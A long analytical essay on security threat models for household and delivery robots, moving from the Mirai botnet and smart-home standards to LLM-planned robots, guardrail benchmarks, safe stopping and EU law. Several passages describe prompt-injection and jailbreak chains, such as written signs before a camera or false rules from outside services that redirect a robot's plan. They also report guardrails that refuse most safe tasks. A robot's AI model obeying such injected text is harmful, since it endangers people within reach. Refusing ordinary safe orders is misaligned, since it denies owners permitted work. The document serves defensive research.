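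In threat models for household internet devices, the attacker wants either the owner's data or the use of the device. *Consumer IoT*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), lists the theft of personal data and attacks on other people's systems as the dangers of a compromised device. The device usually stays in one place and does a few fixed things, so the harm is mostly a loss of privacy or service. The home network is assumed to be mostly safe because the router blocks uninvited connections from outside.

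Much of this picture comes from the Mirai botnet of 2016. A botnet is a group of hijacked devices that one operator commands. Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed how Mirai grew in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. Each infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for others that offered a remote login. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, most of them factory defaults. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak, including cameras, video recorders, routers and printers.

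Its operators used these devices to flood other people's servers with traffic. The researchers counted more than 15,000 attacks in about five months. One attack on security journalist Brian Krebs's website was 35 times larger than the average attack on that site. Another hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find other companies' websites, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. About 71% of the addresses that attacked Dyn matched known Mirai infections, so other devices may have taken part.

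Owners of devices infected with Mirai had little reason to notice. *Testing And Hardening IoT Devices Against the Mirai Botnet* (2020) cites measurements in which an infection barely changed a device's power use in normal operation, although its network traffic rose considerably during an attack. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5% of infections, while most of the targets were in the United States. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but Mirai could infect it again if the password hadn't been changed.

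The remedies proposed in response are suited to this kind of attack. Antonakakis and colleagues recommend random default passwords, automatic updates, and default settings that allow remote access only from the local network or particular providers. Restricting access this way would have stopped much of Mirai, which arrived from the internet, but it relies on the assumption that the local network is safe and leaves the device open to anyone already on the home Wi-Fi. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) relies on a similar assumption when it advises owners of devices without passwords to secure their phone or router instead.

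Other threat models for household devices assume the home is much less trustworthy. One is the threat model for Matter, a common standard that lets smart-home devices from different makers work together. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry group behind Matter, presented this threat model in *Security & Privacy for Security & Privacy Experts* (2021). The presentation lists guests, former users and former owners among the possible attackers. It also considers a compromised gateway, the box that connects a home's devices to other networks, attacking the devices behind it. In its worked example, someone uses one device on the network to hijack another, and the Alliance rates both the likelihood and the impact as high.

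Two of Huang and colleagues' four assumptions, hostile networks and untrusted local devices, were therefore part of at least one major household threat model four years before the audit. Matter's model, at least in this presentation, has no way to record injury. It measures impact by how far an attack spreads (one device, the home network or the whole fleet) and by how much data and control the attacker gains. The top grade for data and control is "complete compromise", which can apply to both a light bulb and a humanoid.

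### The two models compared

The table sets the traditional model beside the one that the previous sections support for robots.

| | Household internet device | Robot in a home or public space |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Personal data, the device's service, other people's servers | Also people's bodies, their belongings and access to rooms |
| Adversary | Remote criminals; in stricter versions, guests and former owners | Also a partner with a valid login, a passer-by, or a hijacked robot nearby |
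| Location | Usually one spot behind a home router | Moves between rooms, or works in streets and lobbies |
| Input channels | Network, app and a few buttons | Also speech, written signs and whatever else the sensors pick up |
| Worst outcome | Spying, loss of service, a large botnet | Serious injury or death |
| People affected | The owner, and strangers whom the botnet attacks | Also anyone within the robot's reach |
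| Recovery | Restart, reset, new password or update | The same steps if the intruder has left them working; none of them undoes an injury |

Like robots, some household internet devices take spoken orders or can put people in physical danger. ETSI's standard covers smart speakers, door locks and smoke detectors, among other devices. A smart speaker takes spoken orders, a hacked lock can let in a burglar, and a smoke detector that somebody has silenced could lead to deaths. But a lock has only two states, so its designer can work out in advance what happens if it is in the wrong one. A humanoid's designer cannot list the consequences of every movement, because the same swing of an arm is harmless in an empty kitchen and dangerous next to a child.

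Mirai's victims were mostly strangers to the owners of the hijacked cameras, so buyers had little selfish reason to pay for a safer camera. If a household robot is hacked, its owner may well be the one hurt, so buyers have more reason to care about its security. This incentive is weaker for robots in public, where a delivery company chooses the machine and pedestrians bear part of the risk.

Recovery is harder because an intruder can interfere with it. In 2018 IOActive infected SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots with test ransomware, software that disables a machine until its owner pays. It also disabled the robots' factory reset. Resetting a Go2 does not help much either, because it lets a stranger claim the robot. The usual advice to switch a device off and on again works only if a restart returns control to the owner.

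### One missing login on four devices

Suppose a light bulb, a camera, a vacuum and a humanoid robot each accept any command sent over the home Wi-Fi without requiring a login, and a stranger has joined that network.

A stranger who takes control of a smart bulb can turn the light on and off, and perhaps learn when the family is at home. This is irritating, but the family can stop it by unscrewing the bulb.

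A stranger who breaks into a family's home camera can watch them. *Consumer, Commercial and Industrial IoT (In)Security* (2021) describes how attackers did this with baby monitors by searching for valid device numbers that still had the default password. The family can't get the pictures back, but the camera shows only what they pointed it at.

A stranger who controls the vacuum can choose where to point its camera. They can follow someone into a bedroom, copy the floor plan and abuse people through the speaker, as the Ecovacs intruders did in 2024. Someone might trip over the vacuum, but it is not strong enough to do much damage by itself.

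The humanoid gives the stranger all of this and the use of its hands. The stranger could make it push someone on the stairs, put a pan on a lit stove or open the back door to an accomplice.

A missing login lets a stranger cause a nuisance with a smart bulb and spy with a camera. Spying is much worse, but the traditional threat model already covers both. A robot vacuum makes the spying worse still. With a humanoid, the stranger can also use force on people and handle the things around them, which is a kind of harm the traditional model doesn't really account for.

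IOActive draws the line slightly earlier, at motor commands that need no authorisation. The vacuum has motors too, so whether the movement can injure somebody seems a better test. That depends on where the robot is as well as how strong it is, since a light machine that cannot hurt anyone on the living-room carpet could do so by falling from a fifth-floor window. In their 2026 tests of three consumer robots, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues sent a HOBOT window cleaner 16 kinds of command, including motor control, over Bluetooth without logging in. They warn that somebody up to about 70 metres away could turn off the suction while the robot was on a window, though they do not report making one fall.

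Ordinary severity scores can miss this step. The same researchers scored the window cleaner's open movement commands at 9.1 out of 10. They gave 9.9 to database passwords they found in the software of another maker, Hypershell, although they had not tried to log in with them. Both flaws are serious, but only the first involves moving machinery. In 2018, IOActive helped develop a separate scoring system for robots to account for safety and surroundings.

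All four devices need the same repair, which is to require a login. How much a maker should spend on protection in case the login fails depends on the device. A bulb maker may reasonably spend nothing, but a humanoid's maker needs another safeguard to stop an intruder from controlling the motors.

### Old mistakes

Most flaws researchers have found in robots are not new, which is a serious problem for Huang and colleagues' claim. If existing guidance already forbids shared passwords, a maker that ships a robot with one has ignored that guidance, and a longer threat model would achieve little.

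Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' list of 38 flaws supports this view. They assigned each flaw to a class in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a general catalogue of software and hardware faults. The most common class was built-in credentials, with six flaws. In 2017 IOActive found nearly 50 flaws in robots from several makers, and it considers the classes of weakness unchanged nine years later. But the catalogue sorts flaws by cause, so it would put a missing login in the same class whether the login protected a lamp or a robot arm.

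A more direct test is to ask which of the Go2's ten flaws a designer would have avoided by following good practice for household devices, with no special thought for robots.

| Would the traditional model catch it? | Flaws in the Go2 | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Yes | Shared encryption key; unchanging introduction message; exposed Wi-Fi password; unchecked certificates; fixed login password; registration by a stranger; cancellation by a stranger | 7 |
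| Only in its stricter versions | Commands from other apps on the owner's phone; copying or replacing software through a port | 2 |
| No | The voice assistant's unsafe answers in Chinese | 1 |

Some of these flaws also belong in a threat model for household internet devices. The 2020 edition of ETSI's standard, as transcribed in StrictDoc's *ETSI EN 303 645 v2.1.1 (2020-06)*, already required that once a device is in use, each password be unique to it or chosen by the user. The Go2's login doesn't meet that requirement. The two registration flaws would be just as wrong on a camera, because a stranger could claim it or take it away from its owner in the same way.

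Whether the traditional model covers the two middle cases depends on which version the designer uses. A version that assumes the owner's phone is trustworthy would miss the first, while one that treats every controller as a possible attacker should cover it. The port is hard to classify because ETSI's standard has a section on software integrity but does not focus on attackers with sustained physical access. The voice assistant is the only case where the traditional model clearly fails. A rule about checking input could in theory cover it, but such rules normally concern malformed data rather than ordinary sentences in Chinese.

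The traditional model would thus have caught seven of the ten flaws that Huang and colleagues found, or nine on a generous reading, so the objection mostly holds for those flaws. Their evidence shows that a maker did not apply device security, but it does not show that device security is unsuited to robots.

The count is weaker evidence about flaws that nobody looked for in the same depth. Huang and colleagues relied heavily on the usual methods of device testing, which mainly uncover the usual flaws in devices. Such an audit would not reveal the misleading signs that steered drones and a small robot car, or a delivery driver who asks to be let in. A robot's threat model should include both, and the traditional model for household devices offers little defense against either.

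Makers also don't always follow the rules that exist. The security-testing company Pen Test Partners reports that it still often finds default credentials, insecure communications and poor update systems when it assesses products against ETSI's standard (Thom, 2026, *EN 303 645 is the baseline, not the finish line*). These are failings of connected devices in general, which supports the objection. But because they persist, designers should plan for some of them to reach the finished robot.

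Sophisticated attacks are also getting harder to exclude from a threat model. The AI agent in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' tests needed about seven hours in total to help find the 38 flaws, against an estimated 33 hours for human experts. The speed-up may be smaller than these figures suggest, because they were not controlled measurements and an independent human team examined one of the three products in about five hours with similar results. Even so, a threat model that leaves out attacks because they need rare expertise will become outdated if software can supply that expertise.

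The stricter household model is nearly enough for a robot vacuum, provided the maker follows it and also accounts for a camera that moves. A humanoid needs the same protections, but its maker must also decide what the robot may still do after someone gets past them, and who may give it which orders. These decisions add to the household rules rather than replace them, and a maker that fails to set unique passwords is unlikely to do better with a more demanding threat model.

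### What cars and factory robots can teach

Carmakers had to connect security with safety earlier. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile connection while a reporter was driving it, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's 2021 security standard, makers rate the damage from an attack separately for safety, money, operation and privacy.

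Robot makers could adopt those separate ratings with little change. A hijacked vacuum and a hijacked humanoid might get the same privacy rating but very different safety ratings, and calling both "completely compromised" hides that difference. The ratings would also stop a maker from treating a camera leak as minor just because nobody can get hurt.

Other parts of car security depend on arrangements that household robots lack. Governments register cars, so a manufacturer can usually trace the owners and recall the vehicles. Antonakakis and colleagues point out that household devices have no public record of ownership and no established way to reach their owners. They suggest that makers should at least collect an email address. That would help with robots too, but a second-hand buyer may never receive the message, and owners who do receive it are not obliged to act.

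A conventional car also has a licensed driver who can brake when something seems wrong. A household robot may be working while its owner is asleep or out, and the nearest person may be a young child. A safety measure that adds little to the price of a car could also double the price of a robot vacuum.

Engineers have long studied how factory robots can kill by accident, and makers of humanoids can use that work to anticipate attacks. IOActive recalls that a woman died at the Ajin USA plant in Alabama when an industrial robot restarted, and argues that a deliberate attack could have the same result. A humanoid maker's list of dangerous accidents, such as an unexpected restart or a grip that closes too hard, is therefore also a first list of what an attacker might try to cause. Safety functions need protection from attackers too, as IOActive showed when it remotely disabled some of them on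 Universal Robots' arms.

The factory's other protections are much harder to copy. Surve and colleagues write that security models for industrial control systems work well for analysing control loops, in which a machine measures and corrects its movement, but are too shallow for a humanoid's AI-driven decisions, free movement and interactions with people. A factory can also train everyone who enters and clear the area around a robot before restarting it. The maker of a household robot has to assume that someone untrained is within reach every time the robot starts to move.

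## What the assumptions require of a robot's design

A designer who accepts these assumptions still has to work out where in the robot each one applies. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) did this for a ground robot that plans its tasks with a language model, and traced three attacks from the point where hostile data enters the system to the movement it causes.

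### From a data-flow diagram to a moving robot

The data-flow diagram shows the programs, the stores of data and the messages that pass between them. The robot in it does little of its own planning. A nearby computer, the edge server, takes the operator's request, adds safety rules and a description of the scene, and sends everything to a language model in the cloud. It then turns the model's reply into commands and sends them to the robot by radio.

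The researchers draw one trust boundary around the edge server and another around the robot. Everything else is outside their control, including the language model. They identify six crossings where outside data can affect what the robot does:

| Crossing | What passes | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and edge server | Requests and status reports | Word a request so that it overrides the rules |
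| Edge server and language model | The assembled prompt and the model's plan | Replace a safe plan with a harmful one |
| Fixed camera to edge server | Video of the area | Show the camera a written instruction |
| Outside services to edge server or model | Maps, weather, site information | Supply a false site rule |
| Edge server and robot | Commands and sensor data | Resend an old command that is no longer safe |
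| Robot and surroundings | Movement and sensor readings | Make the lidar detect obstacles that aren't there |

The analysis used a standard checklist called STRIDE at each crossing, covering impersonation, tampering, denial of responsibility, leaks, blocked service and gaining extra privileges. Network attacks, misleading sensor data and manipulation through language often turned up at the same crossing. For example, all three can arrive over the radio link between the edge server and the robot. A maker that assigns each kind of attack to a separate team therefore needs someone to look at the crossing as a whole.

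Nagaraja and colleagues treat the language model as an "untrusted advisor". It may suggest a plan, but the designer never assumes the plan is safe, even if nobody has attacked the model. The designer does not need to find out whether an unsafe plan came from a jailbreak or a mistake, because the robot needs the same protection in both cases.

The shortest of the three attack chains starts with a malicious request from an operator, or from someone using the operator's login. The user interface checks the form of the request but can't detect malicious intent. The edge server adds the usual context and passes the request to the model, which returns a dangerous plan. The server then converts the plan into commands. No component between the user and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe.

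Another chain starts with writing placed in front of the fixed camera. Software describes the scene in words, the description becomes part of the prompt, and the model treats the writing as an instruction. This can change the whole plan, whereas a misleading picture in an ordinary vision system might make the software mistake one object for another.

In the remaining chain, the model consults an outside service while it plans. The service replies with a false rule, such as a notice that obstacle avoidance no longer applies in this area. The exchange happens on the model provider's computers, so the edge server has no record of it and can't check the reply.

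All three chains end with the edge server sending commands to the robot, so a check there could interrupt any of them. The check has to be repeated for every plan, because hostile text that gets into the robot's stored memory can influence later tasks after the attacker has gone. The researchers also found no tamper-evident log in their design, so after an accident nobody could show whether the operator, the model, a sensor or an intruder had caused it.

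The analysis leaves out poisoned training data, groups of robots, physical destruction, government attackers and anyone who starts with privileged access. It considers one robot with one edge server, so it doesn't cover a maker's cloud service that commands thousands of robots, where the largest known cases occurred. The researchers based each attack chain on published attacks but didn't test any on a physical robot or estimate how likely each chain is.

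### A threat model for a home humanoid

A threat model for a home humanoid can be fairly short. The most important assets to protect are the people within the robot's reach, including visitors and children. Next come the household's privacy, its doors and belongings, and the other devices on its Wi-Fi. The robot's usefulness comes last, because a robot that stands idle usually does less harm than one that obeys an intruder.

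The adversaries include strangers on the network or within radio range, and anyone who breaks into the maker's cloud service. They also include former owners, visitors, children who want the robot to break a rule, and household members who misuse a valid account. Some can buy the same model, take it apart and use AI tools to look for flaws. They may control a phone in the house or a robot next door.

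For each assumption, the designer should name one guarantee that still holds when the assumption comes true:

| Assumption | Guarantee that must survive |
|---|---|
| Someone hostile controls the network | They can cut the robot off, but cannot command it or watch through its cameras |
| Any nearby device may be hostile | Being nearby gives nobody control of the robot, except to stop it |
| People will try to manipulate the model in any language | No wording gives a speaker a permission that the owner has not granted |
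| Someone may arrange the surroundings to mislead the robot | Nothing the robot reads can cancel a safety rule |
| An intruder may control the maker's cloud service or the robot's main computer | The robot's limits on speed and force still hold |

The last assumption is an addition to the four that Huang and colleagues propose. It belongs here because researchers could command the vacuum and lawnmower fleets through the makers' servers. Its guarantee also helps when somebody has fooled the sensors, since a robot that hasn't detected a person will at least not hit them at full force. But it doesn't protect privacy. An intruder who controls the main computer can probably use the cameras, so the household also needs a camera cover that software cannot open.

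This threat model excludes a person with tools and several hours alone with the robot, a maker that deliberately builds a dangerous safety controller, and radio jamming that only interrupts service. It also excludes an owner who orders something harmful that looks like an ordinary task. Excluding the person with tools is hardest to justify to a second-hand buyer, because the seller may have had years alone with the robot.

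#### The same document for a delivery robot

For a delivery robot on a pavement, pedestrians, cyclists and drivers become the most important asset, followed by the parcel and the privacy of people the cameras record in passing. The list of adversaries no longer includes the partner with a shared login, but it now includes thieves, bored teenagers and dishonest employees of the delivery company.

The biggest change is in what the threat model can exclude. Someone can put a small delivery robot in a van and take it apart at home, so its designer can't exclude attackers with tools. No design will protect the stolen robot for long, but the designer can guarantee that nothing the thief finds inside gives control over the rest of the fleet.

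The requirement about nearby devices and the limits on speed and force still apply, but hardly anyone near the robot has authority over it. A passer-by may stop it or ask it to move aside, but only the company may change its destination. A robot that shares a crossing with cars also needs a rule about where it may stop.

### Keys and genuine software

Giving each robot its own identity starts in the factory, where a protected chip in the robot generates a secret key that never leaves the chip. The maker records the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the robot's identity but not to impersonate it.

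During set-up, the phone sends the robot a random challenge, and the robot proves its identity by signing the challenge with its secret key. The phone must then prove that its user has the robot in front of them, for instance by scanning a code under the battery cover. The code should work only while the robot has no owner, or any visitor who lifted the cover could use it. The two devices then agree on a temporary key for that connection and discard it afterwards, so somebody who records the exchange and extracts a key from the robot a year later still can't decrypt the recording.

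Huang and colleagues recommend giving each robot a key rooted in its hardware, using temporary session keys, and requiring proof of ownership that the cloud service can verify. These measures would replace the Go2's shared key and make its registration much harder to hijack. But the cloud service must also check what each key allows, which Shark's failed to do.

Verified start-up protects the robot's software. A small program in permanent memory checks the maker's digital signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the whole system has loaded. If a signature doesn't match, the robot stays off or starts a minimal repair program. Updates go through the same check, and the robot rejects any version older than the one it has.

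This last rule can cause trouble when an update is faulty. Janosik told Computer Weekly that every deployment should have a rollback procedure. A maker can have both protections by republishing the older code under a new version number, as long as that code has no known security flaw. Janosik also recommends releasing updates in stages. If somebody stole the maker's signing key, robots would accept a forged update as genuine, and a staged release would limit the damage.

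A signature shows where software came from, but an intruder may still find a flaw in signed software.

### Checking what the robot is about to do

Even genuine software may pass on a dangerous plan from the language model. The plan reaches the planner in a structured form, such as "carry, soup pan, living room", and looks the same whether the request was in English, Cantonese or a mixture of the two. A check at this point can therefore ignore how someone phrased the request.

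*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, RoboGuard. The designer first writes general rules, in this case to respect people's privacy, harm nobody and avoid dangerous areas. A second language model, which is never given the user's request, uses these rules and the robot's current map to write precise conditions in linear temporal logic, a notation that can express "never" and "not until". If the map shows a person in the corridor, one condition might be that the robot never drives to that spot.

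RoboGuard joins the conditions into a single formula:

φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the formula is true only if every condition holds. A conventional program then tests the proposed plan against the formula step by step. If the plan fails, the robot instead follows one that satisfies the formula. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the formula, but the formula may still omit a danger. In some tests, the second model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool.

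The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful task, including hitting a person, blocking an emergency exit and spying on someone. They worded each in ten ways and ran the requests in three simulated settings, for 210 trials per attack. The most effective automated jailbreak produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see its internal workings and adapt to them. On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of attack succeeded in all 35 trials without protection and in none with it.

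RoboGuard didn't stop any of the ten safe tasks in either setting, though ten tasks are too few to rule out occasional wrong refusals. It also depends on an accurate map. When the researchers told the real robot to find and hit someone, RoboGuard let it explore until a person appeared on the map, and only then added a condition to protect that person. If somebody had tampered with the map, RoboGuard might not have added the condition.

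#### How later guardrails compare

Later systems run safety checks at different stages. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) explains that SELP applies temporal logic while the model is producing the plan. SafePlan first screens the request, then lists the conditions that must hold before, during and after the task, and tests the finished plan against them.

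Developers usually test their own guardrails on tasks they choose, so the results are hard to compare. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six guardrails on the same simulated household robot. They gave it 300 dangerous instructions, each disguised with five kinds of jailbreak, and 300 safe ones. The figures below are from tests with GPT-4o as the robot's planner. For Llama Guard and EMBGuard, they come from the versions that read only the text of the request.

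| Guardrail | What it checks | Dangerous instructions that ended in harm | Time the guardrail took per safe task |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | Nothing | 47.7% | None |
| AgentSpec | Each action, against fixed rules | 35.6% | Almost none |
| RoboGuard | The finished plan | 23.9% | 7.6 seconds |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The request | 20.1% | Under 1 second |
| EMBGuard | The request | 19.7% | Under 1 second |
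| MADRA | The request, by a debate between models | 13.4% | 9.7 seconds |
| RoboSafe | Each action, with a model's help | 5.8% | 22.8 seconds |

RoboSafe did best on dangerous instructions but blocked 91% of safe ones. With it, the robot completed only 11.3% of its safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail. With AgentSpec, the robot completed 63.8% of safe tasks, but AgentSpec stopped the least harm. The text-only Llama Guard blocked 2.7% of safe instructions and had the best average over all the measures, but a fifth of the dangerous instructions still ended in harm.

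RoboGuard halved the harm in this comparison, a much weaker result than its developers reported. One likely reason is that its three rules suit a robot that drives around and inspects things, whereas many household dangers, such as fire and electric shock, come from combining objects that are harmless separately.

*RoboSafe* (2025) reports protection similar to what Wang and colleagues measured, with 5.22% of jailbreak attempts succeeding, but calls the added delay negligible. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop version, so the two groups may have tested different versions. A maker should measure the delay on its own robot before relying on either result.

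With Llama Guard checking finished plans, harm from attacks rose from 21.2% to 34.1% when it was also given the robot's camera picture. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary-looking kitchen may make a dangerous request seem harmless. Without the picture, though, a guardrail may fail to detect a hazard such as a candle next to the curtains. All the attacks in the comparison altered the instruction, so it doesn't show how well the six defenses would work against misleading signs or tampered sensors.

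#### Safe actions that nobody authorised

A plan can pass every safety check even though the robot has no permission to carry it out. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot taking medicine to Nurse Station 101. A notice on the wall says that the station has closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. If the robot follows the notice, it can reach Station 103 without hitting anyone and still deliver the patient's medicine to the wrong place.

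AuthGuard-R requires the operator to approve and digitally sign a short structured order for each mission, specifying the robot, the package, the permitted areas and the deadline. It compares each proposed action with this order and records where each piece of information came from. Text the camera reads may tell the robot about an obstacle, but it can't change the destination. A separate safety check must also approve each action. At home, the same method would stop a delivery driver from talking the robot into opening the door, because no order from the owner allows it.

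Chepuri and Srivastava tested the method with two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. In 240 trials, the models followed a planted change of mission 109 times, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions. The perfect rejection rate is unsurprising, because a changed destination will always differ from the signed one. The harder step comes earlier, when software turns the owner's sentence into a structured order. If the software picks the wrong room or grants too much permission, the signed order will contain that mistake and AuthGuard-R will enforce it. Chepuri and Srivastava call their results preliminary and have not yet run the system on a robot or in a full simulator.

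### Stopping a robot that has to balance

All these checks can fail, so a robot strong enough to injure someone also needs a safety controller. Janosik argues in Computer Weekly that emergency stops, collision avoidance and operating limits should follow fixed rules, and that AI should operate only within those rules. In practice, the controller needs its own processor and sensors for joint speed and force. It must sit between the main computer and the motors so that software can't bypass it.

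The controller should have no wireless connection and accept no changes to its limits over the internet. To fix a mistake in its program, somebody then has to visit the robot or send it back. That is a serious inconvenience, but a remote update channel to the controller would give an intruder a way to remove the limits from every robot at once.

A robot also needs a safe state, the condition it enters when something is wrong. In a vacuum or a wheeled delivery robot, the controller can cut power to the motors, and the machine will normally come to rest. Factory machines commonly stop this way, but a two-legged humanoid would fall over if its motors lost power.

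A humanoid is safe only while its software keeps it upright, so its safe state depends on software that may have failed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". The researchers, who work for Siemens, placed a Unitree G1 EDU in a partly enclosed area of 3 by 1.5 metres, where it picked up small cubes. A light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone stepping through) guarded the open side. If someone broke the beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sent the robot a radio command to halt and keep its balance. The robot could not start again until a person reset the system.

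Established methods could be used to assess the system only up to the moment when the stop command left the controller. What the robot did next could not be certified, because its onboard computer isn't safety-rated and its balancing software is proprietary. An attack makes this gap worse, because someone with root access to the computer that runs the balancing software could make the robot ignore the stop command.

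The safety controller could contain its own simple program for standing still or sitting down, which the main computer couldn't alter. This is difficult because balancing needs fast control of many joints. A maker could avoid the problem by putting the arms and upper body on a wide, heavy wheeled base that stays upright without power. Such a robot can't climb stairs, but for a flat on one floor it seems the better choice until someone shows that a legged robot can stop reliably.

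#### How well humanoids stop today

Researchers have made some progress on reliable stopping. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a fallback program for emergencies and a monitor that estimates whether the robot can still stop safely. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping program for the G1 and two estimators that predict whether it will work. If both estimators predict success over several recent readings, the robot tries to stop on its feet. Otherwise, its joints switch to a damped mode that resists movement, so it falls less violently.

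The stopping program kept the simulated robot upright in 96.4% of 179,650 trials, which started from recorded human movements. It was less reliable when the robot was moving at about 2 to 3 metres per second. Ding and colleagues say a similar learned monitor provides a probability rather than a certifiable guarantee.

An average success rate is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can choose when to press stop. In another simulation, Long and colleagues triggered the stop ten times in each of 59 recorded movements, near the movement's most dangerous moment. The stop failed in 9 of 510 attempts on the movements that their estimator had rated easiest, and in 45 of 50 on those it had rated hardest. Anyone who can send a stop command could wait until the robot is turning quickly or carrying hot soup past a child. A low speed limit indoors would remove many of these opportunities.

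How the robot falls matters too. SafeFall, a system by Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), predicts when the G1 can no longer avoid a fall and moves its body to reduce damage to its sensors, motors and structure. Protecting a person beside the robot might require a different fall, and a home robot should avoid landing on someone even if doing so breaks its arm.

#### Who may stop it

Only people who are physically present should be able to stop the robot without logging in, by pressing a button on its body or speaking a command. A stop command sent from a phone or the cloud should require the same proof of identity as any other command. A moving robot also needs some distance to stop. Rainbow Robotics tells users of its legged RBQ robot to allow up to about a metre on flat ground and more on a slope.

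If a robot halts whenever it loses its connection, as the one in the Siemens test does, anyone who can jam the signal can stop it. Halting is acceptable in a living room, provided the robot puts down what it is carrying and stays upright. A delivery robot halfway across a road should use its own sensors to reach the pavement before it halts. If a humanoid is helping a frail person out of a chair, both letting go and standing rigidly are dangerous. It probably has to lower the person back into the chair before it stops, with its force limits still in place.

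Chepuri and Srivastava point out that false warnings can also keep a robot stopped, which is a drawback of letting signs make it more careful. After several warnings that its other sensors don't support, the robot should ask the owner or operator for help rather than decide by itself that it may ignore the next one.

### Price, delay and convenience

Unique keys and signed software are probably the cheapest of these measures for a large maker. They require a protected chip, an extra step in the factory and servers that must keep running for as long as people use the robots. A safety controller costs more because it needs extra hardware and engineers must test it separately for each type of body. Ding and colleagues needed a safety-rated controller, a light curtain, an emergency stop and special radio equipment for a single robot, but don't give a total price.

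Some protections don't exist yet. Surve and colleagues matched the attacks in their review with 35 defences and found that several attacks on sensors already have concrete countermeasures, but there are few tested defences against attacks through conversation and other human contact. They also scored three humanoids, Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit, at between 39.9% and 79.5%.

How long a check takes limits when a maker can use it. TranSpread's *When AI enters the physical world, safety gets real* (2026), a press release about a survey of the field, says that many existing safeguards need too much computation for real-time use. An owner may tolerate waiting seven or eight seconds for RoboGuard's check before the robot fetches a cup, but a check that slow is useless when a toddler runs in front of the robot. Slow checks should therefore run before the task begins, and the safety controller has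 to handle whatever happens during the task.

Refusing safe orders may be a guardrail's biggest drawback. Suppose a family gives its robot 20 safe orders a day. The robot would refuse about one every two days at the text-only Llama Guard's rate of 2.7%, and 18 a day at RoboSafe's rate. At that second rate, the family would soon look for a way to switch the guardrail off.

Signed missions add another inconvenience if the owner has to approve every request on a phone, even one for a glass of water. The owner could instead approve routine jobs once for each member of the household, and individually confirm only orders that would open the house or could injure someone.

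## Cybersecurity rules for connected products

Unique keys and safety controllers make a robot more expensive, and shoppers can't tell which robots have them. A law can spare careful makers this disadvantage by requiring the same protection from their competitors. The broadest such law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a network or another device. Most of it applies only from 11 December 2027, and until then makers must follow older, narrower rules.

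### The maker's own risk assessment

Under the Act, a maker must assess a product's cybersecurity risks before selling it. The assessment must consider the product's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable uses, how long people will probably keep it, and the conditions of use, including the surroundings it will work in and the assets it has to protect. The maker must also try to limit the effect of an attack on users' health and safety, and keep the assessment up to date for as long as it supports the product.

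The result is close to a threat model, except that the maker chooses which adversaries to consider, within the limits of foreseeable use. For example, a company that sells robot vacuums to families cannot reasonably assume that no guest will ever join the Wi-Fi.

The Act then lists 13 properties that a product must have where the assessment shows they apply. These matter most for a robot:

- The maker knows of no exploitable flaw in it when it goes on sale.
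- It has a secure-by-default configuration, and the owner can reset it to its original state.
- It installs security updates automatically unless the owner opts out.
- It controls who has access and reports possible unauthorised access.
- It protects stored and transmitted data, for instance by encryption.
- It protects commands, programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised.
- Its design limits the ways in and reduces the impact of an incident.
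- Users can permanently erase their data.

"Secure by default" refers here only to how the maker configures the product, a narrower meaning than in Huang and colleagues' proposal. A maker may agree on a different configuration with a business customer if the product is tailor-made. Unitree sells its EDU robots as a standard edition, so they probably wouldn't count as tailor-made, and the company would need another justification for a message bus that accepts commands from any program. The reset requirement could also create a security problem for a robot like the Go2, because a stranger can claim it in its original state. The maker would have to secure the claiming process to meet the access requirement as well.

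In one respect the Act covers more than Huang and colleagues' four assumptions. It treats a cloud service as part of the product if the maker designed or commissioned the service and the product needs it for one of its functions. The servers involved in the Shark and DJI flaws would probably count. The maker's office computers would not, nor would a cloud service that another company designed independently. A language model rented from an outside provider may therefore fall outside the Act, although the maker would still have to address the risk the model's answers create for the robot.

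Makers have to fix security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. A maker that closes down only has to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, and a warning is little help to owners who are locked out of their robot's software.

### Which class a home robot falls into

Most products belong to a default class, and their makers may check their own compliance. The Act sets stricter procedures for "important" products, which it divides into classes I and II, and for "critical" ones. Three class I categories could include a home robot: general-purpose virtual assistants for the smart home; smart home products with security functions, such as cameras and baby monitors; and internet-connected toys that talk, film or track location.

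A product's class depends on its core function, so a robot does not become an important product just because it contains one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes the categories in more detail. According to one of its recitals, reproduced by Europalov, a product may be able to do everything a listed product does and still fall outside the category because its core function is different.

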